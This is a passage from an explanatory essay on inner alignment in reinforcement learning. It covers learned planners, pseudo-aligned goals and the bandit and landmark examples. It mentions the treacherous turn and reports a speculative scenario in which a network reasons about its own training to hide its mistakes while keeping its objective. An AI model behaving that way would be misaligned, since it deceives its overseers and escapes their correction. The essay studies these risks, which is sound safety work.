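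Avoiding RL² does not rule out learned planners. A developer could remove every hidden task variable from training and still end up with an agent that plans.

### Will people write the planner themselves?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that planners of this kind will be the dangerous ones. Commenting on Sharkey's post, he predicted that future AI with human-level general intelligence will plan because people have written a place for planning into its code. He thought a system without this wouldn't be capable of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can act against its overseers. He called this a hunch and acknowledged that evolution produced human planners without anyone designing them.

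Byrnes makes his fuller case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where he argues in part that learned algorithms can run slowly. A trained network performs much the same low-level operations whatever it has learned, and in many networks these are mostly matrix multiplications. If the inner algorithm needs to sort a list, the network has to do it with those operations, while ordinary code can use the chip's fast instructions for comparing and copying numbers. Byrnes expects a learned version of a complicated algorithm to run slower than the same algorithm in ordinary code, possibly by orders of magnitude. He accepts that this doesn't apply to algorithms that suit matrix multiplication.

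He also argues that training that gives a network knowledge of the world reduces its need to learn within a task, because every learning task is easier for a network that already knows the material. The experiments on memorising found something similar, and the slot machines with serial numbers are an extreme case. However, prior knowledge does not always prevent a network from learning within a task. LaMer began with a language model that already had broad knowledge, and it still learned to use failed attempts at MineSweeper, where stored knowledge cannot reveal where the mines are.

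Sharkey replied that his hunch was the opposite. He cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the RL researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods built on human insight. A learned planner might therefore be much better than a hand-written one. Sharkey held this view tentatively, and could also imagine a middle course in which developers give an agent a strong tendency to learn planning without forcing it to.

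Hubinger and colleagues observed in 2019 that the best algorithms for Go and chess used hand-coded tree search, and suggested that building in search may reduce the pressure on a network to learn its own. Guez and colleagues' Sokoban agent managed without built-in search. Language models trained by RL don't fit either case very well. They don't need a hand-coded search procedure, but they can write a plan into their context, where people can read at least some of it.

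### Can the inner algorithm's goal drift from the reward?

The outer algorithm selects networks by their behaviour in training, so it can't select between two goals that produce the same behaviour there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. It earns reward for reaching doors, but it may have learned to reach red things instead. Such an agent, which they call pseudo-aligned, could navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

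An agent that learns within a task can make this error in another way, because it needs some signal of success to learn from. Demski suggested that when rewards are rare, an inner algorithm might do better with its own reward signal that gives faster feedback. The algorithm could use any signal that correlated with the reward throughout training.

The two-armed machine with the bell shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone rewires the bell after training so that it rings only for losses. An agent that has learned to find the arm that rings the bell more often then quickly settles on the worse arm. It wins only about 11 times in 100 pulls, whereas choosing at random would win about 50, and an agent that learns faster wins even less.

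In the 2020 debate, Kaj Sotala argued that the outer algorithm keeps correcting the inner one. On the DeepMind group's theory of the brain, dopamine would do this by continuing to adjust the connections in the prefrontal cortex. Scholl had doubts. He suspected that inner alignment failures do occur in human brains, and mentioned anorexia, which can kill, as a possible case. He was puzzled that people function as well as they do, and wondered whether the brain has some additional safeguard.

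Correction ends when training ends, so it can't help the agent with the rewired bell if the agent's weights are frozen. Even during training, it works only on differences that affect reward, so it does nothing while the bell agrees with the payout. Sotala's argument is therefore strongest for a system that keeps training while people use it, which is how Byrnes expects human-level AI to work.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a capable network that kept its memory across episodes might work out what its training rewards before small weight updates had changed its objective. Updates that followed bad behaviour might then improve its planning until it no longer made detectable mistakes, without changing its objective. They describe this analysis as speculative. It assumes a network that can reason about its own training, and the bandit experiments provide no evidence of that ability.

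Xiong and colleagues' result, in which the goal location moved to a new quarter of the circle, is the closest thing to a misplaced goal in an RL² agent. Their agent may have learned to value the old quarter for its own sake. But it may equally have been seeking the reward while treating goal locations anywhere else as impossible, as Bayes' rule would imply after that training.

These explanations are hard to separate with a behavioural test. Suppose a landmark always stands at the goal in training and somewhere else afterwards. An agent that keeps returning to the landmark might want to reach the landmark itself, or it might be certain that the goal is there. If the landmark sometimes stood away from the goal in training, the agent would learn to doubt that it marks the goal, but the outer algorithm would also penalise an agent that only wanted to reach the landmark. Researchers would probably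 have to examine the activations, as they have with the Sokoban agents, to find out whether the network represents the goal separately from the landmark.
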